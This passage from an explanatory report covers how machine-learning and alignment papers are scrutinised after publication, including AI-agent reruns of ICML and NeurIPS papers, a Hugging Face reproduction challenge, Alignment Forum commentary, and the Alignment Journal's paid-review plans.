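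The easiest way to challenge a paper is to comment publicly on OpenReview. At ICLR, anyone can comment on a submission during review, and the comment appears with the paper. But nobody independent checks it, and the conference doesn't have to act on it. Schaeffer reports commenting that an ICLR 2025 submission suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair recommended rejection, but the conference overruled this and made the paper a spotlight. This is one critic's account, and the conference may have had good reasons to disagree.

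### Large-scale reruns by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents made it possible to check far more papers after acceptance. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reruns. Only 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and eight had more than 80%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. On either basis, fewer than one in ten papers exceeded 80%.

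A failed rerun doesn't necessarily mean the paper's claim is false. Many reruns failed because of missing files or broken software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer online. Others revealed real discrepancies. For example, one paper's main claimed advantage was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, sampled 100 NeurIPS papers at random to avoid the bias towards suspicious or prominent papers. Their agent compared the 87 papers that had available code with that code and reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of which it rated medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones also count as errors. The audit doesn't establish how many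 discrepancies would change a paper's conclusion.

The largest effort was a public challenge that ran for 19 days in July and August. Participants used coding agents to test claims in accepted ICML papers and published logs of what they found. Hugging Face (2026), which hosted the challenge, awarded two points for either fully reproducing or fully refuting a claim, so the scoring favored neither outcome. An automated judge assigned the points.

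In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers, about a third of those ICML had accepted. They fully reproduced 266. For 23% of the papers, at least one claim was refuted or in dispute. Confirmed problems included a faulty theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler added to make texts equally long.

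The 23% is not an estimate of the share of flawed papers. The organisers' software extracted about 16 claims per paper. If participants had tested all of them, and the process wrongly rejected just 1.6% of true claims, the share of flawless papers with at least one false rejection would be

1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁶ = 23%.

Some refutations were wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. But within weeks, authors whom the challenge's organisers contacted had confirmed several of the problems and begun corrections, although Abid doesn't say how many papers were corrected.

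### Alignment work outside conferences

Some alignment research never goes to a conference. AI companies publish technical reports on their own websites, and researchers post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing alignment work. Forum readers can object as soon as a post appears, while authors at ICML 2026 waited about two months for reviews. Commenters also choose what they read, so they are more likely than conference reviewers to be interested in the subject and know it well.

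The disadvantage of open comment is uneven attention. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for this research, observe that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most get no expert review. As an invented example, suppose an expert commenter finds half of all serious flaws, but only one paper in ten attracts such a commenter. Open comment then finds 5% of the flaws. Four assigned reviewers who each independently find only 5% would together find 19%, because every paper gets all four.

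Authors also have no duty to answer a comment after publication and can wait for interest to fade, whereas they risk rejection if they ignore a conference reviewer. Even a published critique may reach few of the original paper's readers. The online journal *Distill* published a reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the reply had 2% as many citations as the original.

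No published study appears to compare how soon open commenters and conference reviewers find the same flaws. In the table of disputed papers, three objections came in the year of publication, but others took four years or more. AxBench, a conference paper, systematically compared steering with prompting a year after Anthropic's steering demonstration. Researchers could compare commenters with reviewers by taking papers that were both posted on the Alignment Forum and submitted to ICLR, and recording when the comments and the reviews first reported each confirmed flaw.

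The Alignment Journal aims to combine the speed of a forum with assigned expert reviewers. It plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, twice that for an excellent review, and $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. Payments were lower in a trial with the proceedings of a 2025 conference. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond to authors afterwards. The trial did not measure whether payment helped reviewers find more errors.

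Each accepted paper will also carry a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer explains its strengths, weaknesses and caveats. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper. Reviewer abstracts could help with unsupported claims, because someone who reads nothing else about the invented sycophancy paper would still learn that it tested only one kind of flattery.

However, the Alignment Journal will not cover most papers on alignment methods. According to its announcement of scope, it welcomes refutations of published results, but editors will reject benchmark papers and "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance" without review. It had begun inviting submissions and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. In the comments on an earlier announcement, MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), a founder wrote that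 the journal did not yet plan to take replications of empirical work, though the editorial board could change this.

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research in economics and policy, may fill some of the remaining gaps. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), it asked whether to evaluate more technical AI safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal. One candidate was a post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning scales, so The Unjournal's evaluators could in principle review work that was never submitted to a conference. No programme appears to pay for routine reruns of alignment methods.
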